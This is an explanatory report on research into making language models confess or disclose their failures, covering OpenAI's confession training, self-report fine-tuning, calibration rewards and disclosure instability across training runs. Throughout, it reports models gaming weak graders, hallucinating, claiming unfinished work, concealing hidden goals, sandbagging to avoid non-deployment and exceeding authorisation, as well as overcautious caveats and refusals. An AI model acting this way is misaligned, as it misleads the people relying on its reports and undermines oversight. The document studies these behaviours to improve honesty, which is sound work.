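When one score covers both the work and the report on it, a model that admits a fault risks losing reward for the work. Giving extra reward for admissions can teach the model to give up early. In December 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a method to avoid both problems. Their model answers first, then writes a separate account, called a confession, of where the answer fell short. Training scores the confession only for honesty.

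### How confessions work

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure, which the company tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking:

1. The model answers a request, and the usual graders score the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on.
2. A system message then asks for a confession. The model lists every instruction, stated or implied, that the answer should have met, says whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls.
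3. A separate reward model scores the confession on how complete the list is, how accurate the verdicts are and how well it covers the uncertainties.
4. Training applies this score to the text of the confession alone. Nothing in the confession can raise or lower the reward for the answer.

According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used 25% of training examples for confessions and did not train the answer on those examples.

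Suppose an agent fails to fix the leap-day crash and instead writes code that recognises the test and returns the expected result. If the grader accepts this code, the agent earns its reward. It can then earn a second reward by admitting what it did, without losing the first. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to a tip line where people can turn themselves in, collect the reward and keep what they gained from the offence. The agent also has no reason to fail on purpose, because the reward for the confession never reinforces the answer.

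A model could still lie in its confession if lying earned a higher reward. OpenAI's grader has no record of what really happened, so a model can fool it. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty should nevertheless be the easier way to score well. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so it does better by cheating. Lying in the confession may also work half the time. But the model can show exactly how it cheated, and if the grader accepts this account more than half the time, an honest confession earns a higher reward on average.

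### Is there a motive to confess too much?

The reward is for accuracy, so a false confession should score badly. If the grader were always correct and rewarded correct admissions and correct denials equally, the model would do best to confess whenever its estimated probability of a violation was above 50%.

Real graders may treat admissions of failure and claims of success differently. A grader can check an admission such as "the first sentence has only 11 words" by counting the words in one sentence, but to check "I followed every instruction", it has to look for every possible violation. Other admissions, such as "I may have misread what you wanted", are hard to refute even when false.

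In an invented example, a grader accepts 95% of true admissions of failure, 90% of true denials and 50% of false denials. If it also accepts 80% of false admissions, admitting failure gives the model the better chance of acceptance unless it is at least 82% sure that it complied. If the grader accepts only 10% of false admissions, that threshold falls to 36%. Whether the method encourages false admissions therefore depends on how well the grader catches them.

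Rewarding the model for covering uncertainties could also encourage it to list needless ones, and OpenAI's description mentions no penalty for doing so. Gabriel Wu, one of the researchers, has said that the grader seemed to give higher scores to longer confessions. A longer confession contains more sentences that a reader might take as an admission. Wu also reported that, on some tests, the model confessed slightly more often after training to things it had not done.

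### What the model confessed to

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, including hallucination, cheating and breaking instructions. It reports that, averaged across the tests, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of responses. This is a share of all responses, so it depends on how often the model misbehaved. If the model had misbehaved in 10% of responses, it would have failed to confess to almost half of its violations.

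A summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, gives more useful numbers. When the model misbehaved, it confessed at least half the time in 11 of the 12 evaluations. Across the five that tested for hallucination, the results were:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| **Hallucinated** | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| **Did not hallucinate** | 11.0% | 42.2% |

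The published shares add up to 95.3%, so rates calculated from them are approximate. The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations. It also confessed after about 21% of the answers that contained no hallucinations, and about 22% of its confessions were false.

If we treat a confession as a failure report, the false success rate is 7% and the false failure rate is 21%. The criterion *c* is about +0.3, which is on the cautious side, whereas the agents in the robot benchmark leaned towards claiming success. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but this is one of the few results in which false reports of failure outnumber missed failures.

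OpenAI attributes nearly all the missed confessions to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise that it had made a mistake. It describes errors in confessions in general as benign, but does not break down the false confessions separately. Some of these may be lucky guesses. A model that invents a date and happens to be right has not hallucinated by the test's standard, but it has good reason to confess that it was guessing, and a delegator might want to know that.

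Training may not have caused most of the false confessions. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. When the model had not misbehaved, training made little difference, and most confessions correctly denied the bad behaviour or did not mention it. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say plainly that it had failed an objective and less likely to say that it was unsure.

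Training had the opposite effect in one test, where the model had been told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. This gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose, and after training it more often left out this motive. In most of these cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say why.

Models with no confession training also make false confessions, at rates that differ widely between models. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports rates of 17.5% to 20% for Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, and 0% to 2.5% for newer Qwen models.

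### When the grader is easy to fool

OpenAI also tested the method with a deliberately weak grader. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, so the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whatever its real length. As training went on, the grader caught fewer of the violations.

The same weak grader scored the confessions, but they became more accurate. By the end, the model confessed to nearly 100% of its violations. Barak and colleagues report that confessions were also highly accurate when the model had complied, so it had not just learned to confess every time.

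This supports the argument that the truth is easier to defend than a lie, at least for a fault that is easy to point out. A grader that cannot count 12 words can still confirm the count once the confession lays it out. Confirming that an agent has misjudged the design of a database is much harder.

### Did the main answers change?

Confession training gives the model no direct reason to make its main answers more honest. OpenAI reports that the model admitted bad behaviour in confessions even when it hid that behaviour in the answer, and describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour rather than prevent it. The training could still make the main answers somewhat more honest, since the same model writes both. But neither OpenAI's announcement nor the follow-up by Barak and colleagues reports whether those answers became more candid or more hedged.

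The honesty of the main answer can change even when training doesn't target it. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) repeated the same training 20 times without rewarding admissions, and the share of failures the model disclosed ranged from 26% to 90% across runs.

### Teaching by example

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) describes a simpler method, self-report fine-tuning, which needs no reward model. The researchers wrote 385 school-level questions and made two examples from each, one with a correct answer and one with a false answer. In each example, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies truthfully. They trained GPT-4.1 to imitate both the initial answer and the follow-up reply, so it learned to give false answers as well as to admit them.

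In another, quite different test, the model had to complete a long task while also pursuing a second goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more. Its instructions told it to keep this goal confidential. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether it had a hidden objective.

The untrained model always denied having a hidden objective. The trained model almost always admitted it, and claimed to have one in only 0% to 1% of cases where it had none. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives it admitted with the share of admissions that were true, was 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 before training. When asked follow-up questions, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. It still pursued the hidden objectives about as successfully as before training.

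The low rate of false admissions provides little evidence about underclaiming. To answer correctly, the model only had to check whether its instructions contained a secret goal, not judge whether it had achieved anything. An admission counted as correct even if the model had failed at the secret goal. An agent reporting on a bug fix can't learn from its instructions whether the fix works.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues collected hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer. Training the model to disown those answers had little effect on its honesty elsewhere. Training it to stand by them, and to disown the correct answers, restored much of the effect on honesty. The model seems to have learned to report what it believes, even if the belief is false, so an agent that wrongly believes it has repaired a database will still report a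 repair.

### The price of learning to lie first

Li and colleagues' training, which taught a model to give false answers, also made it less likely to follow its developer's instructions when a user's conflicted with them. It did so 61% of the time, down from 72%. The researchers found no significant drop in its scores on three difficult tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge once they prompted it to reason step by step.

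A 2026 follow-up by Chaurasia, Tan and Li found a larger problem on simpler questions. They asked factual questions that GPT-4.1 normally answers correctly, and a model trained with the original method got 43% of them wrong.

They tried to avoid this by having the model confess its own mistakes. They asked GPT-4.1 a set of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, and kept the ones it sometimes got wrong. Using the same questions and wording, they trained one version to disown wrong answers it had given and another to disown wrong options it had never chosen.

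| | Trained on wrong answers it never gave | Trained on its own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on facts that GPT-4.1 normally gets right | 48% | 11% |
| Confession rate for wrong answers minus rate for right ones, under orders to conceal mistakes | 48 points | 5 points |
| Share of its own wrong answers it disowned | 27% | 47% |
| Share of other wrong answers it disowned | 89% | 89% |

Training on the model's own mistakes largely solved the factual problem. (The write-up gives the untrained model's error rate as 9% in one place and essentially zero in another.) But the model also lost much of its honesty. When told to argue for an answer and conceal any mistake, this version did no better than the untrained model. It was also much less likely to admit a hidden goal.

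Chaurasia and colleagues could not explain the difference. One possibility was that the model believed its own mistakes, so disowning them was not the same as admitting a lie. If so, it should have learned more from mistakes it made occasionally than from those it made most of the time, but training on either kind worked equally badly. Another possibility was that it had learned to reject only its own answers, but it rejected other wrong answers as often as the first version did.

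They call this a negative result and conclude that the original recipe is suitable only for auditing. Li and colleagues had already tried an auditing setup in which an unmodified agent did the work and a separate trained copy answered questions about the transcript. The copy was slightly worse at detecting hidden goals and considerably worse at giving the details, but the unmodified agent kept its accuracy.

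All of these results come from GPT-4.1, and most of those in the follow-up come from a single training run per version.

### Did training make the models more honest?

Sam Marks, whose group at Anthropic has studied similar training, argues that such training improves honesty only if the model would otherwise have lied in the training examples. Teaching a model to say that elephants are larger than mice will not make it more honest, because it already says so.

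Li and colleagues' results fit this. Before training, GPT-4.1 correctly said whether its previous answer was true 99% of the time, so there was almost no dishonesty to correct. Training it only to give false answers reduced that figure to 72%. When the researchers trained only the admissions and supplied the false answers as text, the model became much worse at revealing hidden goals on two tasks and gave no details on any task. Training on the false answers damaged the model's factual accuracy, but it also seems to have given the honesty training some dishonesty to correct.

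Marks applies the same test to confessions. OpenAI's training tasks gave the model no particular reason to lie in its confession, and the untrained model already confessed fairly well. OpenAI found no cases in which the trained model had deliberately left something out, but Wu checked the untrained model in the same way and found none either. Training therefore cannot have removed deliberate omissions from these tests, and Marks suspects that it made the model more thorough.

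Marks first suggested the model might have learned only to satisfy the grader that trained it. Wu replied that the tests used a different judge, which checked whether the confession described a specific misdeed, and Marks withdrew the suggestion. Boaz Barak, another of the researchers, agreed that the tests were not designed to provoke dishonest confessions and that the untrained model did well. He still thought the trained confessions were better and more precise, and saw scale as the method's main advantage. Developers can add it to all of a model's reinforcement learning because it needs no special examples of lying.

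They disagreed most about the word-counting experiment. Wu thought training had made the model more honest in this experiment while it was learning to cheat. But OpenAI had not run the same experiment without training the confessions, a comparison that would settle a good part of the dispute. Wu expected confessions to be much less accurate without that training, and Barak expected them not to improve. Marks thought they might improve anyway, because in Marks's unpublished experiments models that learned to cheat did not become more likely to conceal it when asked.

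Marks's group also tested whether a model can learn never to lie in a separate section of its output. They marked the section with special tags and trained the model to be truthful there. This worked no better than training its ordinary answers to be honest and adding the tags afterwards. Marks still thinks the idea could work, but the result weakens the case that separation itself makes confessions honest.

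Models without confession training may report their failures less reliably in other settings. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had tested for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably report this when asked. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that there were five models and that they acknowledged wrongdoing less than half the time. These evaluations would be good tests of confession training because they leave a lot of concealment or confusion to correct.

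Marks's distinction matters more to a delegator when the agent has something to gain by hiding a fault than when it has made an ordinary mistake. A more thorough account of an ordinary mistake is useful whether or not the agent would have lied, but thoroughness alone may not help against deliberate concealment.

A reader of Barak and colleagues' post raised a different objection, that a model might learn to confess only to faults a human grader would notice. If it says "this is fine" about a subtle error, checking the confession is as hard as checking the work. Another reader replied that training on varied cases could strengthen a general habit of honest reporting, even if some rewards were wrong. But consistent errors in the rewards are more worrying than random ones, and a grader that never notices subtle faults will consistently reward a model for leaving them out.

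### What reaches the delegator

A delegator who reads only the final report gets no direct benefit from confessions. Someone has to ask the model for one, then pass the answer on to the delegator or use it to decide which work to check.

A delegator who does read the confession could benefit considerably. In the hallucination tests, about 44% of answers contained a hallucination. With no confessions to read, it would be worth checking every answer if accepting a bad one were more than about 2.3 times as bad as doing a check. When the model did not confess, only 6% of answers contained a hallucination, so the delegator could accept those unchecked unless accepting a bad one were more than about 16 times as bad as doing a check.

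This depends on failures being common. If the model hallucinated in only 5% of answers and its two error rates stayed the same, about four in five confessions would be false. A delegator who received a false confession with every fifth or sixth sound answer might soon stop reading confessions. A confession that covers every instruction is also long, and most of it will describe things that went right.

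Adding a section for problems to the final report may not achieve the same thing. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave gpt-5.6-sol 100 agent logs in which a database query had never returned, along with a question that needed the query's results. The model had to answer the question and then fill in a structured record that had a place for anything unresolved.

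In 70 of the 100 cases, the answer did not mention the missing data, and in none of those cases did the record mention it either. Seventy records stated that nothing remained open. On matching logs in which the query did return, no answer or record falsely reported missing data.

Asking the model to "Be honest in your response" did more for someone reading only the answer. Answers that did not mention the problem fell from 73 to 9 out of 100. Most of the answers that did mention it still gave a figure based on the old data, with a caveat. Unlike with confessions, the model was not trained to write Rocchia's records, earned no separate reward for them and wrote them together with the answer. The experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered.

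## Training the report itself

Confession training doesn't change the final report, so developers have also tried to change how models report their work. They have rewarded models for admitting that a task is impossible, taught them to decline questions they can't answer, and rewarded them for accurately stating how likely they are to be right. Researchers have also looked for ways to keep later training from weakening a model's existing habit of admitting failure.

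All of these methods target overclaiming. They might also cause underclaiming, but only some of the studies measured how the methods affect reports of sound work.

### Rewarding admissions on impossible tasks

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes described actions it had not taken, claimed to have finished tasks it hadn't, or invented past experiences. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) attributes this behaviour partly to reinforcement learning, because an attempt that fools the grader can earn a high reward.

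When it trained o3's successor, gpt-5-thinking, the company included tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded the model for honestly admitting this. Some coding tasks required network access or hardware that the agent did not have, or were far too large to finish. For other tasks, OpenAI disabled the tools or removed something essential, such as the image that a question was about. It then measured how often each model's response was deceptive:

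| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle that the agent cannot remove | 47% | 17% |
| Questions that need a browser, with the browser broken | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a chart, with the chart removed | 87% | 9% |

The coding rate fell for 10 of the 11 types of obstacle. These tests closely resemble the training tasks, so large improvements are not surprising. The improvement was smaller on AbstentionBench, which includes unanswerable and badly posed questions. There, gpt-5-thinking declined 53% of the questions it should have declined, and o3 declined 44%.

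OpenAI also ran a monitor over the models' reasoning in conversations representative of ordinary use. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. In an internal test, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of deceptive conversations. The share of correct flags may be lower in ordinary traffic, where deception is rarer.

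None of these results shows whether the model also began to report failure on tasks it could do. The tests in the table contain only impossible tasks, and a model that declined every question would get a perfect score on the AbstentionBench measure that OpenAI reports. Ordinary traffic includes many feasible tasks, but the monitor looked for responses that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions, so it would not flag an agent that wrongly believed it had failed.

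When developers train a model on tasks they have made impossible, they know whether an admission of failure is true, so the grader can reward only warranted ones. But obstacles may be much more common in training than in real work. Suppose an error message appears in 90% of impossible tasks and 5% of possible ones. If 20% of training tasks are impossible, 82% of training tasks with the message are impossible, so the model learns to give up when it sees it. If only 1% of real tasks are impossible, only 15% of real tasks with the message are impossible, and the model would be wrong about 85% of the times it gave up because of the message. A test for this problem would need possible tasks that produce the same error messages.

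The gains also proved fragile. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the next two versions, which the company developed with largely the same approach to safety:

| Deceptive responses | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had led to deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Browser broken | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
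| Chart removed, flexible answer format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Chart removed, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |

GPT-5.2 was better in ordinary use but worse on two of the problems that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to admit. OpenAI attributes part of the higher failure rate on missing charts to instructions such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to say that there is no chart. Guo and colleagues found the same effect with fixed answer formats. But the rate also rose by 20 percentage points when the format was flexible, so strict instructions can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI considers some of the increase on coding arguably benign because, when a task did not match the code it came with, GPT-5.2 tended to make a real attempt by writing the missing program from scratch.

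OpenAI has since begun to track one kind of excessive caution, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the behaviours it estimates from representative conversations. An agent that keeps asking for permission wastes the delegator's time, but it hasn't falsely reported a failure. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built a new test that uses difficult or impossible tasks to measure whether the agent exceeds its authorisation. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in none. An agent could pass this test and still misreport the task's outcome.

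An agent that admits when work is impossible may still hide that it skipped work it could have done. The GPT-5.6 models admitted skipping work in no more than 10% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews.

### Teaching a model to decline questions

Researchers have measured both errors for longer in answers to factual questions than in agents' reports of their own work. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) wanted a model to say "I don't know" when it lacked the answer, without declining questions it could answer. They could not directly observe what the model knew, so they compared its answers before and after training.

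In the invented example below, the original model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly:

| Original model's answer | Correct after training | Wrong after training | Declined after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (60) | 50 | 2 | 8 |
| Wrong (40) | 2 | 10 | 28 |

The over-conservativeness score is the share of questions the original model got right that the trained model declines, here 8 of 60, or 13%. The prudence score is the share that the trained model declines among questions the original model got wrong or declined, excluding any the trained model now gets right. Here that is 28 of 38, or 74%. The honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness, here 80%.

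A model that answers everything and a model that declines everything both get an honesty score of 50%, so the score rewards neither extreme. If we treat answering as a claim of success and declining as a report of failure, over-conservativeness corresponds to the false failure rate *G*, and prudence to one minus the false success rate *F*. Doubling the honesty score and subtracting one then gives 1 − *F* − *G*, the same quantity that Richardson's model uses for the value of a forecast. The score therefore weights both errors equally, which suits only some delegators.

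To train the model, Yang, Chern and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat 8,000 trivia questions and sampled several answers to each. Their simplest method counted a question as known if the share of correct answers reached a threshold. The model then learned to repeat a correct answer to each known question and to give a fixed apology for each unknown one. A second method put a statement such as "I'm about 90% confident" before answers to known questions. A third used all the sampled answers but replaced the wrong ones with the apology, so a question that the model got right three times in ten would add three correct answers and seven apologies to the training data.

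The researchers report that these methods made the models markedly more honest by their measures, with little loss of helpfulness on other tasks. Telling the model it could decline was not enough.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show the same trade-off in 2025 models. The company publishes the shares of right and wrong answers, and the remainder should be roughly the share of questions each model declined:

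| Model, without web access | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

For every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 49 fewer wrong answers than o4-mini and only two fewer right ones. If o4-mini had declined as many questions as gpt-5-thinking-mini, but at random, it would have lost about 12 right answers. The newer model therefore seems reasonably good at identifying questions it would get wrong. However, it may also be able to answer some questions that o4-mini could not, and those extra right answers could mask others that it withheld. Measuring over-conservativeness requires results for each question, and OpenAI gives only totals.

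Such training had very different results in the 2026 experiments described earlier. The model trained by He and colleagues learned an adjustable threshold, while the one trained by Che and colleagues almost stopped answering questions, even those it could get right. That model would score close to 100% on the over-conservativeness measure in *Alignment for Honesty*.

It is less clear how far this applies to agents' reports. Rewards can move a model's threshold for claiming success both when it answers questions and when it reports on its work. But an agent that wrongly reports failure has still done the work, so the delegator can recover it by checking, and a researcher can test it directly without having to guess what the model knew. A model that declines a question leaves no answer to check. Agents can also gather evidence to resolve their uncertainty, such as by running a program again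 after a bug fix, while a model answering a trivia question from memory can do little except express its uncertainty. Training an agent to decline more often could therefore teach it to express doubts that it should have resolved.

An agent's report usually contains many claims. If an agent has fixed the crash but not run the slow tests, its report should say both. Training on single questions, each with one answer or one apology, gives the agent no practice at reporting both what it did and what it didn't do.

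### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model at MIT to state its confidence, using a reward based on the Brier score. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Writing *y* = 1 for a correct answer and *y* = 0 for a wrong one, its reward is

*R* = *y* − (*q* − *y*)².

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
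|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

Unlike a penalty on false claims alone, this reward also discourages underclaiming. A model that gives a right answer but reports no confidence in it receives no reward.

As with the plain Brier score, the model earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right, *p*. Its average reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model never gains by deliberately answering wrongly. A logarithmic score would not have this property, because it has no lower limit. If a logarithmic term replaced the squared one, the model would earn 1 + ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. A calibrated model with a 30% chance of being right would then average about −0.31, while one that deliberately answered wrongly at 0% confidence would get zero. Answering wrongly on purpose would be the better strategy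 whenever the chance of being right was below about 65%.

This reward also favours better checking, as the plain Brier score does. An agent with a 30% chance of success averages 0.09 without a check and 0.30 with a perfect one, so checking is worthwhile if the penalty for it is less than 0.21. An agent that can't check has little reason to attempt hard tasks.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They compared their method with ordinary training, which rewards only right answers. They also trained models on mathematics problems.

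| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Multi-paragraph questions** | | | |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| **Six other question sets, same models** | | | |
| Before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary training | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Calibration reward | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
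| **Mathematics, separately trained models** | | | |
| Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary training | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Calibration reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

Training a model to state its confidence accurately barely reduced the accuracy of its answers. On the multi-paragraph questions, the confidence of the model given ordinary training had an average squared error of 0.37, the same as its share of wrong answers, which is what we would expect if it claimed to be nearly certain every time.

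Much of the improvement came from lowering confidence overall. A model that was right 62% of the time and always said "62%" would have an average squared error of about 0.24. The calibration reward reduced the error from 0.37 to 0.21, so most of that fall could have come without the model distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of 0.69 shows that it did learn to distinguish them to some extent. But that is no better than the weaker agent's confidence in *CURA*, so a delegator who rejected most of the wrong answers would again lose more than half of the right ones. These measures count excessive doubt about right answers, but Damani and colleagues do not report it separately.

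The calibration reward reduced error more than asking the model to think about its uncertainty did. The same instructions to analyse its doubts lowered the ordinarily trained model's calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the reward had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis, and used less than half as many words. When asked the same unfamiliar question several times, it still gave contradictory answers with high confidence.

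In one variant of this training, the researchers had a model imitate 500 worked analyses of uncertainty before training it on mathematics. This version was the best calibrated, but its accuracy on other kinds of question was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the imitation step. *RL-ARC* (2026) describes a later method that keeps the same basic reward and also uses the confidence a model states while it is still reasoning.

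Damani and colleagues tested their reward on questions and mathematics problems with a single checkable answer, not on agent tasks. In the closest experiment with agents, Hathidara's household game, a similar reward did not help the model tell successful attempts from failed ones at the same task.

### Twenty runs of the same training

Some models already admit failure fairly often, but developers may accidentally train this behaviour away when they train the models to solve more tasks. Feng and colleagues studied this with Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the model has to combine four numbers to reach a target.

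The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to report failure by imitating 865 correct solutions and 135 unsuccessful searches that ended with a statement that no solution had been found. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. They repeated the reinforcement learning 20 times with different random seeds, which changed the order of the problems and the model's random choices. They tested each resulting model on 20 problems where the model had failed and reported failure before reinforcement learning.

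| | Lowest run | Highest run | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of failures disclosed | 0.257 | 0.903 | 0.185 |
| Share of attempts that solved the problem | 0.340 | 0.490 | 0.047 |

Training did not generally reduce disclosure. The average rate after training was 0.628, compared with 0.677 for the starting model, but ten runs ended above the starting rate and ten below. The better solvers disclosed about as often as the others, so a developer who ran the training once and looked only at the solve rate could not tell whether the model had become more or less likely to disclose.

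When the models did not admit a failure, they either presented the wrong answer as correct or ended without comment. Depending on the run, they did the first after 9% to 28% of failures and the second after 0% to 51%, so omissions varied more than overclaims.

Tiny differences between training runs could greatly change final disclosure. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues kept the seed and the mathematics the same and changed only how the computer divided each batch of examples, which altered the rounding of some calculations. Final disclosure ranged from 0.186 to 0.848. In another experiment, they continued training a half-trained model ten times with different random choices. Disclosure ranged from 0.112 to 0.880, the widest spread in eight such tests.

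The researchers think this happens to any behaviour that the reward doesn't constrain. To test this, they taught the model to begin half its answers with "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined which half, the phrase appeared in anywhere from 0% to 90% of answers after further training. When a marker in the prompt indicated whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly.

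Disclosure also varied widely with a larger model, with a different model family, and on a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid. It did not vary widely with some other models, and a different training algorithm produced a much narrower range, from 0.673 to 0.814. The instability is therefore a risk to test for, but not every developer should expect it.

Even with evidence that it had failed, the model did not always report the failure. The researchers stopped failed attempts just after the last calculation, where an admission could begin. When the model resumed from there, it admitted failure 76% of the time. Inserting the paragraph break that preceded admissions in the training examples raised the rate to 83%. Adding a message that the answer was wrong made no clear further difference, but supplying the first two words of an admission helped much more. In this format, at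 least, helping the models begin an admission seemed to matter more than giving them evidence of failure.

### Anchoring the model to its starting point

To keep disclosure stable, Feng and colleagues added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They call it failure-conditional reference anchoring, because it applies only to wrong answers in the correct format. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as the reference. For each token, or word fragment, in a wrong answer, training compares the probability that the two models give it. If *r* is the logarithm of the reference model's probability divided by the current model's, the penalty is proportional to

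e^*r* − *r* − 1.

This is zero when the two probabilities are equal. It is about 0.31 when the current model has halved the probability of a token, and 0.19 when it has doubled it. The grader doesn't need to recognise an admission, because the penalty discourages all kinds of drift in failed attempts.

With anchoring, the standard deviation of disclosure across the 20 runs fell from 0.189 to 0.089. (The first figure differs slightly from the 0.185 above because the researchers sampled the models' answers again.) The solve rate also fell by about six percentage points, from roughly 42%. Slower learning explains part of the drop in standard deviation, since unanchored models with a similar solve rate had a standard deviation of 0.139.

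The effect on overclaiming was different for a model with seven billion parameters:

| After a failed attempt | 1.5B, no anchor | 1.5B, anchored | 7B, no anchor | 7B, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted failure | 69% | 72% | 52% | 84% |
| Falsely claimed success | 18% | 18% | 27% | 14% |
| Said neither | 14% | 10% | 21% | 2% |
| Change in solve rate (percentage points) | | −6.0 | | +6.9 |

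For the smaller model, anchoring made the runs more alike but did not change the average false success rate. For the larger model, it roughly halved overclaims and nearly eliminated silence, and the solve rate was also higher. Feng and colleagues warn against concluding that anchoring has no downside for large models, since this result comes from one model on one task. On the shortest-path task, the small model's disclosure became much more consistent with anchoring, but its solve rate was about eight percentage points lower.

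Ideally, developers would protect the admission while letting the rest of the answer improve. The researchers tried this by anchoring only the end of each failed answer, or only the 16 tokens around the point where an admission could begin, and found no clear benefit. Anchoring only the failed reasoning worked about as well as anchoring the whole answer, and reduced the number of solved problems by a similar amount. This is probably because the same reasoning leads to both solutions and admissions.

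### What direct reward did

Feng and colleagues also tried rewarding disclosure. In a small Countdown experiment with a single seed, the reward could create admissions or bring them back, provided the model still produced them occasionally. On coding tasks, the reward had no effect once admissions had disappeared from the model's samples, because reinforcement learning can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs. A developer who wants to reward admissions should therefore start before other training has removed them.

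Anchoring can keep the model making admissions that the reward can reinforce, but it cannot make up for a reward that encourages false claims. When the researchers combined anchoring with the reward on coding tasks and also rewarded the model for merely claiming that tests had passed, its reports did not reliably match the real test results.

They also examined whether ordinary training reduces honesty as a side effect. When a model's attempts at the same problem include successes and failures, training makes everything in the failures less likely, including the admission at the end. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding the admission from this effect raised disclosure by 19 percentage points. Three larger experiments, with 15 to 20 pairs each, showed no clear change.

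Feng and colleagues also ran their classifier on 4,010 correct answers from the 20 unanchored runs. It labelled 62 of them (1.5%) as admissions of failure, with individual runs ranging from 0% to 5.2%. They did this to validate the classifier, so some of the 62 may be labelling errors rather than real underclaims. Either way, false reports of failure were rare, although a model can confirm a correct Countdown solution with simple arithmetic. They give no equivalent figure for the anchored models or for those they rewarded for admitting failure, where an increase in underclaims would matter most.

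## What changed in released models after honesty training

OpenAI's GPT-5 models became more candid about some failures and less candid about others from one version to the next. Anthropic reported a broader improvement for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic said the model was about four times less likely than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. Within days, some users complained that the model attached a caveat to everything.

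This makes Opus 4.8 the most useful public case for asking whether a released model has gone from overclaiming to excessive doubt. Anthropic measured how often the model hid problems, but almost everything known about its needless caveats comes from people's impressions.

### Summarising a session that went wrong

The main test appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, a report on the model's pre-release testing. Anthropic takes a coding session that partly failed and presents it to the model as the model's own work. A test may still be failing, a requested feature may be missing, or the agent may have made a design decision without the user's approval.

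Anthropic then adds a message in which the user asks for a summary, either as a status report or as the description of a proposed code change. The user is neutral in some messages and praises the work in others ("Looks like you did a great job!"), but never asks whether anything went wrong. The model passes if it raises the important problems anyway.

Opus 4.8 failed to raise them 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that only a small number of organisations could use. Anthropic calls this a five-fold drop, but the rates differ by a factor of more than seven. It also reports a nearly 17-fold drop from Sonnet 4.6, which would put that older model's rate at around 60%.

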